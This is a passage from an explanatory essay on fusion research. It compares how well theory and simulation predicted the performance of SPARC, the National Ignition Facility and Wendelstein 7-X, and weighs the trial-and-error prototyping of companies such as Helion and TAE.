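Even so, EAST and several earlier machines have exceeded the density limit given by Greenwald's formula. The formula summarizes how people have usually run tokamaks. It leaves out the wall, so researchers relying on it could miss that changing conditions there can allow higher densities.

### Why stronger magnets shrink the machine

SPARC's designers wanted a small machine too, but they assumed H = 1 and used a stronger magnetic field. This may seem odd, since *B* has an exponent of only 0.15 in the formula. The field helps mostly by letting the plasma carry more current. A plasma with too much current for its field twists out of shape and escapes. Designers therefore keep a quantity called the safety factor above about 3:

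safety factor = (5*a*²*B* / *RI*) × a number that depends on the plasma's shape

If two machines have the same proportions, *a* grows in step with *R*, so the current they can safely carry is proportional to *R* times *B*. Doubling the field lets a machine of half the radius carry the same current. Since the Greenwald limit is the current divided by the area of a circle of radius *a*, the smaller machine can hold a plasma four times as dense. It loses its heat sooner, but the higher density offsets this in the triple product.

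| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ring | 6.2 m | 1.85 m |
| Magnetic field | 5.3 T | 12.2 T |
| Plasma current | 15 million A | 8.7 million A |
| Greenwald limit (10<sup>20</sup> per m³) | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Confinement time by IPB98(y,2) | 3.6 s | 0.77 s |
| Predicted gain | 10 | 11 |

SPARC has about 2 percent of ITER's volume. ITER's designers knew that a stronger field would allow a smaller machine, but the best superconductor of the time worked only up to about 13 tesla at the coil, which leaves 5 or 6 tesla in the plasma. Copper coils could produce stronger fields, but they would use too much electricity in a power plant. SPARC's coils use a newer superconducting tape that works in much stronger fields.

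Butt and colleagues estimate that a machine producing 500 megawatts of fusion power would need a radius of at least 6.3 metres with the older magnets, which is almost exactly ITER's size, and at least 2.8 metres with the new ones. They call this a crude lower bound because it includes no space for shielding and doesn't account for stress on the magnets or heat removal.

### SPARC's margin

SPARC's designers aimed for a gain above 2 and chose a machine for which the formula predicts about 11. In *Predictions of core plasma performance for the SPARC tokamak*, Rodriguez-Fernandez, Howard and colleagues (2020) calculated that the gain would be 5 if confinement fell one standard deviation short of the formula's prediction. It would still be above 2 if confinement were only 0.7 times the prediction (H = 0.7).

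They also tried four other formulas fitted to the same kind of data. Three predicted gains between 12.3 and 13.2, but the fourth predicted only 3.0. They dismissed the fourth because its makers had left out Alcator C-Mod at MIT, the only compact, high-field tokamak in the database. This is a good reason, but it also means that the favourable predictions depend heavily on how closely that one machine resembles SPARC.

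Comparing plasmas by ratios that have no units gives further evidence that SPARC is a shorter extrapolation than ITER. One such ratio is the width of the particles' spirals divided by the width of the plasma. Two plasmas with the same ratios should behave alike whatever their size, much as a model aircraft in a wind tunnel behaves like the real one. *Performance Projections For SPARC*, which analysed an early version of the design, found that SPARC is closer than ITER to the middle of the database on these ratios, and that some past discharges match it on all of them at once. The match is less informative about the walls, which account for much of the remaining uncertainty.

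The three-variable formula of 2026 predicts a shorter confinement time for SPARC, 0.68 seconds instead of 0.77, and a version with a fourth variable predicts 0.58 seconds. These times correspond to H factors of about 0.88 and 0.75, which would use up much of the margin but not all of it. The operators would have to raise the current by at least 10 percent to recover the original gain.

Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues then made a second prediction without the confinement formula. They used a fast, simplified model of turbulence for the core and a separate model for the height of the pedestal, and got a gain of 9.0. They regarded the two methods as completely independent and called the agreement remarkable. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods used the same density, the same heating and nearly the same assumptions about impurities, so they were not completely independent. The simulated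 plasma also had only about 70 percent of the net heating that another fitted formula requires for H-mode, and a prediction of good confinement is of little use if the plasma drops out of H-mode. The researchers expected that operators could fix this shortfall with slightly different settings.

### What simulations can now predict

Simulations are now most reliable for the core of a plasma whose edge conditions are already known. In a 2025 study of ITER, Nathan Howard of MIT used one of the most detailed turbulence codes available and predicted that ITER would reach its planned gain of 10. *Unlocking the secrets of fusion's core with AI-enhanced simulations* (Mullen, 2025) explains how Howard reduced the computing required. A machine-learning program built a faster approximation of the detailed code, compared the two, and improved the approximation wherever they disagreed. The first case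 took 14 rounds of the detailed simulation. A second case, in which ITER produced almost as much power with about half the heating, took only three more.

Simplified models can also reproduce results from existing machines about as well as the fitted formulas do. *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions* reports an average error of 19 percent on part of the database. Such models also offer separate evidence on the disputed exponent for size. *Full-radius integrated modelling of the H-mode confinement dependence on plasma size* describes one that predicted confinement in ASDEX Upgrade, JET and Alcator C-Mod. Its predicted confinement improves with size about as fast as in the 1998 formula and faster than in the refit, which is encouraging for ITER.

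The edge of the plasma is harder to simulate. The Garching code can now reproduce steady plasmas in either mode within a week or two of computing. *Pre L-H Transition Radial Electric Field and Transport Validations* (2026) reports that another set of simulations matched the heat flowing through the edge of ASDEX Upgrade as the plasma approached H-mode. But those simulations used measured temperatures and densities as inputs, which aren't available for a machine that hasn't been built.

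Muraca, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Modeling of SPARC H-mode Scenarios*, examined how much such gaps matter by running 284 simulations of SPARC. They varied the amount of tungsten in the plasma, the purity of the fuel, the pedestal's pressure and the ratio of two temperatures at the edge. The pedestal's pressure and the temperature ratio affected the gain most. As long as there was not too much tungsten, the gain stayed above 5 with the planned heating, and above 2 when they added enough heating to keep the plasma in H-mode. But about a quarter of the simulations never reached a steady state, because tungsten radiated so much energy that the plasma collapsed. The models cannot yet calculate how much tungsten will come off SPARC's walls, so the researchers chose a range based loosely on measurements from other tokamaks.

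## Fusion machines designed from calculation

SPARC's designers could check their simulations against decades of results from other tokamaks. The designers of two other machines had much less to compare with and relied more on calculation. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laser machine in California, used simulations to plan experiments far beyond the reach of earlier lasers, but the first results fell short by a factor of more than 1,000. Physicists in Germany used a computer to find the shape of the plasma in Wendelstein 7-X, a magnetic machine, and the plasma has mostly behaved as they calculated.

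### How lasers compress a capsule

NIF's fuel capsule is a hollow shell about two millimetres across, lined with frozen deuterium and tritium. X-rays from the metal can around it vaporize the outside of the shell, and the recoil drives the rest inward at about 300 kilometres a second. Most of the laser energy never reaches the fuel. In the December 2022 shot, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, of which the capsule absorbed about 0.25 and the fuel received about 0.02, according to *Inertial Fusion Energy*, a lecture by a Livermore physicist (Grace, 2026).

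Hot fuel is hard to compress, so the fuel should stay cool until the last moment. A single hard push would send a strong shock through it and heat it too early, so the laser starts at low power and steps up, sending a series of weaker shocks through the shell. At the end, the centre of the fuel, called the hot spot, becomes hot enough to fuse, while colder, denser fuel surrounds it. Helium nuclei from the hot spot heat this outer fuel until it burns too. The fuel holds together for only about a ten-billionth of a second.

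The capsule's radius shrinks about 35-fold, so small errors in its motion become large relative to its final size. A shell that starts one millimetre from the centre and stops at 0.03 millimetres travels 0.97 millimetres. If one side lags by 1 percent, it ends up about 0.01 millimetres out of place, which is a third of the final radius.

Bumps on the shell cause trouble because they grow. When a light fluid pushes a heavy one, any ripple between them gets larger, just as water poured on top of oil breaks into fingers and sinks. In the capsule, the hot vapour is the light fluid and the shell is the heavy one. In the simplest theory, a ripple of wavelength *λ* on a surface pushed through a distance *d* grows by a factor of roughly

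exp(√(4π*d*/*λ*))

A ripple with a wavelength of 0.1 millimetres would grow more than a thousandfold as the shell was pushed half a millimetre. In practice the growth is slower, because the X-rays keep stripping away the rippled surface. The ripples can still carry shell material into the hot spot, where it radiates heat away.

### The campaign of 2010–12

NIF opened in 2009, seven years late, at a cost of $4 billion instead of the planned $2.1 billion, according to IFP. Its designers chose a gentle laser pulse that would keep the fuel cool and compress it strongly, because their simulations showed this would give the highest gain. They expected from one to tens of megajoules of fusion energy. The experiments produced less than a thousandth of even the cautious estimates, according to *Optimism is not a strategy* (2022), a paper on the campaign's lessons by NIF physicists Hurricane, Callahan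 and colleagues. In 2011 Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, said that "some science discovery may be required."

The features that raised a design's gain also made the implosion more sensitive to flaws in the capsule and the laser. According to Hurricane and colleagues, people had assumed that a design with a high predicted gain also had a large margin against failure, but the margin was large only if the capsule imploded almost perfectly.

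Livermore physicists later simulated a shot from March 2012 in detail, adding the known flaws separately and then together. One of the flaws was the "tent", an extremely thin membrane that holds the capsule in place. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce the results:

| Conditions | Neutrons produced |
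|---|---|
| Simulation of a perfectly round implosion | 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| With uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| With the tent only | 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| With all flaws, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| With all flaws, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Measured in the experiment | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The tent did the most damage of any single flaw, because it injected fingers of cold fuel deep into the hot spot. Roughness on the capsule's surface cut the yield fivefold by itself.

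Together, these flaws reduced the yield about 50-fold, which does not explain the whole shortfall. Each neutron corresponds to about 2.8 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules of fusion energy, so even the perfectly round implosion would have produced only about 93 kilojoules. One likely cause of this already weak implosion was the can, which contained gas and needed a long laser pulse. Rosen (2014), a review of the programme, reported that more than 16 percent of the laser light interacted with the plasma in the can in unwanted ways. These interactions weakened the push on the capsule, made its shape harder to control and produced fast electrons that could heat the fuel too early.

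The detailed simulation came within about 40 percent of the measured yield, but by then the physicists knew the result and which flaws to include. They could explain the failure much better than they had predicted it, though not completely. Strongly compressed fuel resists compression more than the simulations predict, and Hurricane and colleagues list several possible reasons, including very small ripples and errors in the assumed properties of matter at such pressures.

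### The route to ignition

After 2012 the researchers put more effort into experiments on single problems, which showed that several faults had been spoiling the implosions at once (Edwards, 2014). In 2013 they tried a laser pulse with a stronger start. This heated the fuel earlier and limited how far they could compress it, but made the shell more stable. The yield rose, and for the first time they could show that helium nuclei from the fusion reactions were heating the fuel. They had accepted a lower theoretical gain for a design that worked better with real capsules.

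In simulations of one of these shots, the tent did much less damage, and the uneven X-rays were now the largest known fault. The designers then replaced the plastic shell with diamond, which allowed a shorter laser pulse and less gas in the can. Both made it easier to keep the implosion round. Next they made the capsule larger relative to the can, so it absorbed more of the energy. By November 2020 they had reached 0.1 megajoules, with fusion supplying much of the fuel's heat. Marconi had improved his receiver similarly, but he could test a change the same day.

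Capsule makers also cut the number of pits and voids about a hundredfold and narrowed the tube that fills the capsule from 10 micrometres to 2. Instruments that recorded X-rays and neutrons from the hot spot showed its shape and drift speed, which helped the designers work out what had gone wrong in each shot. A review by the NIF team, summarized in AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), credits these improvements, better three-dimensional simulations and a more energetic laser.

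On August 8, 2021, a shot produced 1.35 megajoules from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light. The plasma met Lawson's condition for ignition, although the gain was only 0.7. When the team repeated the shot, the yields varied widely because the design was extremely sensitive to flaws in the capsule. The following year engineers raised the laser's energy to 2.05 megajoules. The physicist Annie Kritcher and her design team used the extra energy to drive a thicker shell, which simulations suggested would keep the hot spot cleaner. The first test produced more than a megajoule despite defects in the capsule. The next major attempt, on December 5, 2022, produced 3.15 megajoules for a gain of 1.5.

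Hurricane and colleagues had argued earlier that year that NIF made more progress through steps like these than through ambitious designs that "swing for the fences while downplaying potential problems." The December result supports their argument. But simulations helped researchers choose each step, including the thicker shell, so the later success came from theory as well as experiment.

### The 74 percent forecast

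Livermore researchers also changed how they made predictions. They could not calculate the flaws in the next capsule, so they estimated them from past shots. Kustowski and colleagues describe how the researchers ran about 30,000 simulations of an imploding capsule, varying eight inputs such as the unevenness of the X-rays, the timing of the shocks and the amount of mixing. They then trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next stage required about a million runs.

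For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, they then searched for the combinations of flaws that would reproduce the measured yield, temperature and other results. This gave them a statistical picture of how NIF's implosions usually go wrong. Finally, they ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to match them, and calculated how the usual flaws would affect the design.

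Spears, Brandon and colleagues published the model in *Science* in 2025. Their paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, reports that the model predicted ignition with a probability above 70 percent before the December 2022 shot. News reports, including Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, gave the figure as 74 percent. But the forecast the team showed the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot was 50.2 percent, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 percent. Kelli Humbird, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics raised the figure from 50 to 70 percent. The 74 percent therefore probably comes from a version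 revised after the shot, although the summary in *Science* presents it as a forecast made beforehand.

One success can't show which figure was better, since a success is only about 1.5 times as likely under a 74 percent forecast as under a 50 percent one. The model's other predictions are better evidence. It gave the August 2021 design a much lower chance of ignition, 7 percent in one version and 17 percent in another. It also predicted the new design would produce two to three times the 2021 record, and the actual ratio was 2.3. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the new design also agreed with the model.

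The model had a much easier task than the designers of 2010, because the laser energy had risen by only 8 percent and the new capsules were likely to have the same kinds of flaws as the old ones. The method combines a mechanism, the simulated implosion, with something like a fitted formula for the flaws. It doesn't explain where the flaws come from, so it could fail with a capsule made in a new way. An earlier attempt to combine simulations with experimental data had cut prediction errors from as much as 110 percent to less than 7 percent, according to *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (Kawamoto, 2021). Debbie Callahan, who spent 35 years at Livermore, said in *Focusing on fusion* (Johnston, 2026) that the simulation codes are still "not quite good enough" and that experimental data play a huge role in improving a design.

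### More energy, and still a wide spread

NIF produced 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. A year later the team tried a capsule in which the concentration of an added element changes gradually through the shell. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that this capsule appears to tolerate mixing better. Its first shot produced 5.0 megajoules, and the second, in April 2025, produced the record 8.6. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the increase to a better-made target and more accurate laser pulses. Fifteen years after the first campaign began, NIF had reached the range of yields its designers originally expected, though with a very different design.

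Yields still vary a great deal. NIF produced 2.4 megajoules in June 2025, using a can modified to let X-rays out, and 3.6 megajoules that October in a test of plutonium samples. Debris from the shots has also damaged the final optics, so operators temporarily lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules should be ready in 2032 if it is funded, and the laboratory expects it to allow yields above 30 megajoules. This is another extrapolation, because the yield would be more than three times the record, from a laser pulse about a quarter more energetic.

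### Wendelstein 7-X: finding a shape by computer

In any doughnut-shaped fusion machine, the magnetic field must twist as it goes round, or the plasma's particles drift out. A tokamak gets much of the twist from a current in the plasma, which can become unstable and cause a disruption. A stellarator gets all of it from the shape of its external coils, so it can run continuously and largely avoids disruptions.

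The American physicist Lyman Spitzer designed the first stellarators in the 1950s from a theory that treated the plasma's particles as independent of one another. His first machine reached about half the temperature he expected and lost its plasma far too quickly. IFP reports that a later one, the Model C, reached a million degrees for a thousandth of a second, while Soviet tokamaks of the time reached ten million degrees and held their heat for up to twenty times as long. Princeton converted the Model C into a tokamak in 1970. Science-first design failed in this early case because Spitzer's calculations, though correct, relied on assumptions that did not hold.

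Physicists later understood one way that stellarators in particular lose particles. The twisted coils make the magnetic field stronger in some places than in others, and some particles become trapped in the weak spots, where they bounce back and forth and drift steadily outward. In a hot plasma, this leakage can grow as the temperature to the power 3.5, so doubling the temperature would multiply it by about 11.

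In the early 1980s the American theorist Allen Boozer showed that, in suitable coordinates, the drift depends only on how the strength of the field varies, not on its direction. A field that looked very irregular could therefore hold particles well. Jürgen Nührenberg and colleagues in Garching used this result to search for good shapes by computer. They described the surface of the plasma with a set of numbers, calculated the field inside it, scored the result and changed the numbers to improve the score. A good shape had to keep trapped particles circling within the plasma and stay stable as the pressure rose. It also had to produce very little current of its own, because that current would distort the field. Once they had the shape, they calculated what coils would produce it.

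The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics built the resulting machine, Wendelstein 7-X, in Greifswald, on the Baltic coast. It has 50 twisted superconducting coils and 20 flat ones around a ring of plasma with a radius of 5.5 metres. Assembly took more than a million working hours because small errors in the coils' positions could ruin the magnetic field. The machine produced its first plasma in December 2015.

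### Which predictions held

For the first test, which needed no plasma, a team led by Thomas Sunn Pedersen fired a beam of electrons along the magnetic field lines and swept a fluorescent rod through the vessel. The rod glowed wherever the beam struck it, and pictures of the glow showed the shape of the field. In 2016 the team reported that the field matched the design to better than one part in 100,000.

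Experiments with plasma then showed that the self-generated current was small and changed with the coil settings as the theory predicted. In 2018 the machine set a record triple product for stellarators. For the most important test, Craig Beidler and colleagues later calculated how much heat the drifting particles would have carried away from the same plasma in other stellarators, scaled up to the same size. The loss would have exceeded the available heating, so those machines could not have sustained the plasma. This is strong evidence that the optimized shape works, although the comparison is partly a calculation, since nobody has built the other machines at that size.

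Turbulence unexpectedly limited how hot the plasma could get. When operators fuelled the plasma with gas and heated it with microwaves, its nuclei stayed at about 1.5 keV, or 17 million degrees, even when they added more power. The designers had reduced the losses from drifting particles but left turbulence out of the optimization, because nobody could calculate it well enough in the 1980s. Operators later found that they could weaken the turbulence by firing pellets of frozen hydrogen into the plasma, which makes it denser in the middle.

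In May 2025 they used about 90 such pellets to sustain a high-performance plasma for 43 seconds. Its triple product exceeded the best tokamak result for plasmas lasting that long, though tokamaks have done much better in shorter bursts. In the same campaign the machine ran for six minutes with a total heating energy of 1.8 gigajoules. The plasma's pressure, averaged over its volume, also reached 3 percent of the magnetic field's pressure. The designers had aimed for stability up to about 5 percent, so experiments have not yet fully tested that prediction, or the related one that fast particles stay confined best at high pressure.

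### Why one set of predictions did better

Both machines were large extrapolations from earlier ones. NIF's laser delivered about 60 times the energy of Nova, its predecessor at Livermore. The plasma in Wendelstein 7-X has more than 20 times the volume of the plasma in Wendelstein 7-AS, the stellarator where the institute had tested parts of the design. The size of the extrapolation therefore doesn't explain why the German predictions held up so much better.

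The underlying physics explains more of the difference. A magnetic field follows from the shape of the coils and the current in them by laws known since the nineteenth century, and the drift of a single particle in a known field is almost as well understood. The builders could also measure the field before they made any plasma, and correct small errors with extra coils. NIF's designers, by contrast, needed to know how diamond, plastic and hydrogen behave at pressures that few experiments had reached, and how intense laser light interacts with plasma. They also had to predict whether the fuel would ignite. Just below ignition, a slightly slower or less even implosion can cut the yield many times over, and ripples grow in a way that magnifies any error in the starting conditions.

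The comparison is a little unfair to NIF, because its designers had promised fusion energy, while the designers of Wendelstein 7-X had promised only a plasma with certain properties. Wendelstein 7-X uses no tritium and was never meant to produce useful fusion power. If its designers had also tried to predict its temperature from first principles, they would probably have been wrong too, because of turbulence. Start-ups that now design stellarators by computer include turbulence in their calculations, but no one has yet built a large machine to test whether those calculations are correct.

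## Building fusion prototypes in series, and what each trial costs

Some fusion companies have tried to make progress mainly by building one machine after another. In 2016 David Kingham, the chief executive of Tokamak Energy, told Cartwright that the company's method was to build a machine, learn what it could from running it, and go straight on to another. Kingham accepted that this "may sacrifice a depth of understanding about the science," but hoped to learn a great deal about how to engineer tokamaks and their magnets. Tokamak Energy then had 14 permanent staff and $14 million from investors, and its current machine was 50 centimetres wide.

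Steven Cowley, who ran Britain's public fusion laboratory, thought building prototypes in series suited light bulbs better than reactors. Edison could make 50 bulbs, see which worked best and try again. But if a prototype costs millions or billions, Cowley said, "you need science so that you don't have to build 50."

### When theory is worth its price

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the cost of a trial. Suppose that each trial costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier trials. On average the builder needs 1/*p* trials, so

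expected cost = *c* / *p*

Now suppose that the builder could first spend an amount *T* on theory, which would raise the chance of success from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>. The theory pays for itself if

*T* < *c* × (1/*p*<sub>0</sub> − 1/*p*<sub>1</sub>)

Cowley's remark suggests a chance of 1 in 50 without theory and perhaps 1 in 3 with it. The prices below are only examples.

| | Light bulb | Fusion machine |
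|---|---|---|
| Cost of one trial | $100 | $500 million |
| Expected cost at 1 in 50 | $5,000 | $25 billion |
| Expected cost at 1 in 3 | $300 | $1.5 billion |
| Most that the theory is worth | $4,700 | $23.5 billion |

The theory saves 47 trials in both cases. The money saved on the bulb would not pay a physicist for long, but the money saved on the machine would pay for a large national research programme. Edison did better than the table suggests, because other people had already worked out the circuit theory he used, so he got it almost free.

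The time needed to build each prototype strengthens Cowley's argument. Helion, a fusion company in Washington State, has built seven prototypes since it was founded in 2013. At that pace, fifty machines would take more than ninety years.

But the formula assumes that builders learn nothing from a failure. Suppose instead that each failure doubles the next machine's chance of working, so the chances are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 percent, and the seventh machine is certain to work. The average number of machines then falls from 50 to about 5. A builder who started at 1 in 3 and learned equally fast would need about 2, so the theory would be worth about $1.6 billion instead of $23.5 billion. The doubling is invented, but it shows that Kingham's method can be reasonable even with expensive machines, if builders learn enough from each one.

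Failures can also have a common cause, which supports Cowley's side. Suppose there is an even chance that a type of machine cannot work, and that if it can, each trial succeeds 1 time in 25. The first trial still has a 1 in 50 chance of success. But after 100 trials the builder has a 51 percent chance of having had no success, compared with 13 percent if the trials were independent, each with that same chance. If a calculation revealed the common fault at the start, the builder could avoid paying for the whole series.

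### Shots and machines

The cost of a trial also depends on what counts as one. A fusion machine can fire many times, and each firing, or shot, can test different settings. Tri Alpha Energy, a Californian company later known as TAE, built its C-2U machine in less than a year, according to Scientific American's *Can Small Fusion Energy Start-Ups Conquer the Problems That Killed the Giants?*. Its crew fired up to 100 shots a day, and 50,000 in two years. Even if the machine had cost $100 million, each shot would have cost $2,000, much closer to the cost of Edison's bulbs than to Cowley's billions. In April 2016 Michl Binderbauer, the company's chief technology officer, told the engineers to dismantle C-2U and reuse its parts in its successor, C-2W.

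Shots are cheap only on an existing machine. They can reveal an unexpected way of running it, as a shot on ASDEX did with H-mode in 1982, but they can't show how a much hotter machine would behave. TAE's plasma reached about 10 million degrees and lasted five milliseconds. Scott Hsu, a Los Alamos physicist with no connection to the company, thought TAE had "essentially solved the stability problem." Cowley was less impressed because the Joint European Torus could already hold a plasma at 250 million degrees for half a second.

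TAE also wanted to fuse protons with boron, a reaction that produces hardly any damaging neutrons but needs about 3.5 billion degrees, 350 times what C-2U had reached. Binderbauer was betting that the plasma would continue to hold its heat better as it got hotter. "We don't have data in this regime," he admitted. More shots on C-2U could not have supplied that data, and even C-2W was due to reach less than 1 percent of the necessary temperature.

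### Helion's seven prototypes

Helion's machines are long, straight tubes. Magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma, similar to a smoke ring, at each end. Each ring, called a field-reversed configuration, carries its own magnetic field and partly holds itself together. Magnets fire the two rings at each other, and they merge in a narrow middle section, where a stronger field compresses them until some of the fuel fuses. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils. Chris Pihl, a co-founder of Helion, compared the process to a diesel engine in an interview with the technology writer Abrams.

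A machine of this kind needs no steam turbine, and Helion says it can recover electricity with an efficiency of more than 95 percent. Polaris, the seventh prototype, can store 50 megajoules for each pulse. If the circuits return 95 percent of that, fusion has to add only 2.5 megajoules of electricity for the machine to break even. If they return 85 percent, fusion has to add 7.5 megajoules. In Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called this "a real advantage for Helion" if it works.

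The prototypes have improved steadily by some measures. The sixth, Trenta, fired about 10,000 pulses over 16 months and reached 100 million degrees before Helion retired it in 2023. Polaris started up at the end of 2024. In January 2026 it became the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium, and Helion (2026) announced a temperature of 150 million degrees. Ryan McBride, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan who reviewed some of the data, said the data showed evidence of both the fusion and the temperature. His comment appeared in Helion's press release, but it is still better evidence than the company's claim alone.

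The series has also been fairly cheap. Helion had raised a little over $1.5 billion by September 2026 (Stiffler, 2026, *With a headcount topping 800, Helion opens Seattle office*). Even if the company had spent all of it on prototypes, they would have averaged about $210 million each. The true average is probably well below that, because the money also pays for factories and a power plant. Polaris must have cost much more than the early machines, though.

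Helion has done worse on its main goal. In 2021 it expected Polaris to produce net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as soon as 2024. It has published no results showing that Polaris has done so. The company has since changed the goal to demonstrating "electricity from fusion." Helion explains in *Converting fusion energy into electricity* that "net" was less clear than it had intended. Engineers will measure the voltage of the energy-storing capacitors before and after each pulse and try to show that some of the returned energy came from fusion. Polaris could pass this test while using far more electricity than it made. A builder who works by trial needs a result that clearly separates success from failure, as Marconi had when he measured range. The new goal is a weaker test of whether Helion's method is leading to a power plant.

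Meanwhile, Helion is building that plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. It is supposed to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts, and Helion will owe penalties if it fails to deliver. In June 2026 the state health department granted the plant two radiation licences, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). But Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and one of its directors said that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* that in October 2026 the company was in line for a federal award of up to $175 million to develop chips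 that can handle its electrical pulses.

Helion is paying for its next machine, Orion, before it has the main result from its current one, Polaris. This saves time if Polaris succeeds. If Polaris fails, the company may have to rebuild part of Orion to use what it learns from the failure.

Helion has also decided that its trials cost too much. In 2026 it began building Tiny Merge, a machine about eight feet long and less than an eighth the size of Polaris. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* reports that the larger prototypes left important questions open and that new results raised more. Engineers planned to study first how the plasma rings form and merge. Helion's earlier machines had already tested this, but a small machine lets engineers try more variations for the same money. They must then extrapolate from Tiny Merge to Orion, however, and the rings may behave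 differently at higher energies. When GeekWire visited, Helion expected to have about two years to work the findings into Orion's design.

Being able to build reactors cheaply and repeatedly would still matter after one worked. Helion hopes to make many small generators in factories, which might bring the price down quickly. The experience rate is the percentage by which a product's cost falls each time the total number built doubles. At a rate of 5 percent, the thousandth plant costs about 60 percent as much as the first, and at 20 percent it costs about 11 percent as much. In *Nuclear energy*, Tang, Noll and colleagues expect low rates for the main magnetic and laser designs and conclude that these designs are unlikely to become competitive.

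### Could all seven have the same fault?

John Slough, a physicist who helped found Helion and did much of the research behind its design, has since broken with the company. He argues that Helion fires the rings together so fast, and squeezes them so hard, that they become unstable and lose their magnetic field before enough fuel has fused. David Kirtley, the chief executive, replies that Slough relies on "dated" one-dimensional models, and that the pulses end before many of the instabilities have time to grow. If Slough is right, Helion's failures have a common cause, and another prototype of the same kind would fail too.

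Other critics have focused on the fuel Helion eventually wants to use, deuterium and helium-3. It produces fewer and less energetic neutrons than deuterium and tritium, but it must be heated to about 200 million degrees. Kirtley and a colleague, Richard Milroy, published a physics case for it in 2023, assuming that the nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them. This would save energy, because only the nuclei fuse and heat in the electrons is mostly wasted. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and colleagues replied that ordinary collisions pass heat from the nuclei to the electrons, which makes the requirements "much more demanding." Helion says the nuclei only have to stay hotter for the length of a pulse.

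Some energy is also lost as it moves back and forth between the capacitors and the coils. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026) calculates that most of the magnetic energy in such a machine fills the empty space around the plasma instead of heating the plasma, so losing a small percentage of it in the circuits can outweigh the energy gained from fusion. The paper also finds that with a peak field below 25 tesla, the plasma would have to hold its energy for more than 10 milliseconds, while Helion's reaction lasts a fraction of one millisecond. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas, who doubts that a machine like Polaris could overcome its losses, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude," though he said he was on the pessimistic side about all fusion companies.

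So far the published evidence favours the critics. Polaris's temperature shows that the rings survive long enough to become very hot, but not how long the plasma keeps its heat, and Helion has published little about that. Helion may be right that the critics underestimate how much energy the circuits recover, but outsiders can't check this without measurements from Polaris. Carter, who is sympathetic to the design, said that without more data "it is hard to fully assess where they're headed."

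### Physics that other people paid for

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of a group at MIT, has skipped the series of prototypes. SPARC will be its first fusion machine, and in August 2026 the company expected to start it up within months. It could do this because universities and national laboratories had already built dozens of tokamaks, and SPARC's predicted gain is based on their measurements. Governments had paid most of *T* in the formula above before the company existed.

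Builders of less conventional machines use public research too. Michel Laberge, who founded General Fusion in Canada to compress plasma with pistons, doesn't think a machine like ITER would make a good power plant. But he values the physics that ITER's researchers were learning. "We want it, we need it," he told Cartwright. Binderbauer said that TAE had benefited "tremendously" from ITER's work on superconducting magnets. A start-up's budget therefore understates what its approach has cost, and comparing that budget with ITER's makes trial and error look cheaper than it is.

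ITER is nearly the opposite extreme from Edison's approach, with a great deal of research behind a single enormous trial. Its sponsors planned to produce the first plasma in 2016. By that year they had moved the date to the mid-2020s, and the estimated cost had tripled from about €5 billion to €15 billion. Scientific American put the cost at $20 billion at the time, and expected full operation no earlier than 2035. ITER was still under construction in 2026.

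This record shows a weakness in Cowley's argument. Science can reduce the number of machines researchers need to build, but that does not mean they should build only one. At the 2016 estimate, ITER cost as much as forty of the $500 million machines in the table. Designers of a project that size also have to settle the design long before it can run. ITER's designers chose their magnets before the superconducting tape that SPARC uses was available. A series of smaller machines could have adopted the tape sooner. ITER's research style is only part of the reason for the delay, though, because seven members, including the European Union, China, Russia and the United States, have to agree on how to run it.

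### Is any of these companies engineering-first?

Heninger (2025), in *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, divides private fusion companies into academic and non-academic ones. Academic companies have founders from university or government fusion research, use designs that physicists have studied for decades, and publish their results. Non-academic companies have founders from outside the field, try novel designs, and treat their results as trade secrets. Heninger, who used to work in fusion, counts Commonwealth and Tokamak Energy as academic but finds Helion "frustratingly on the boundary." Helion's founders studied plasma for spacecraft engines, and the company publishes some papers, but fewer about its recent machines.

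The division affects how much companies learn from each trial. When a company publishes a failure, its competitors can avoid repeating it, and an academic company can learn from trials it didn't pay for. Heninger also says Commonwealth supplies its superconducting tape to other fusion companies, including likely rivals. He expects that in fifty years the academic companies' successors will produce more electricity than Helion's. This is one insider's judgement, and he says most of his evidence comes from knowing people in the field.

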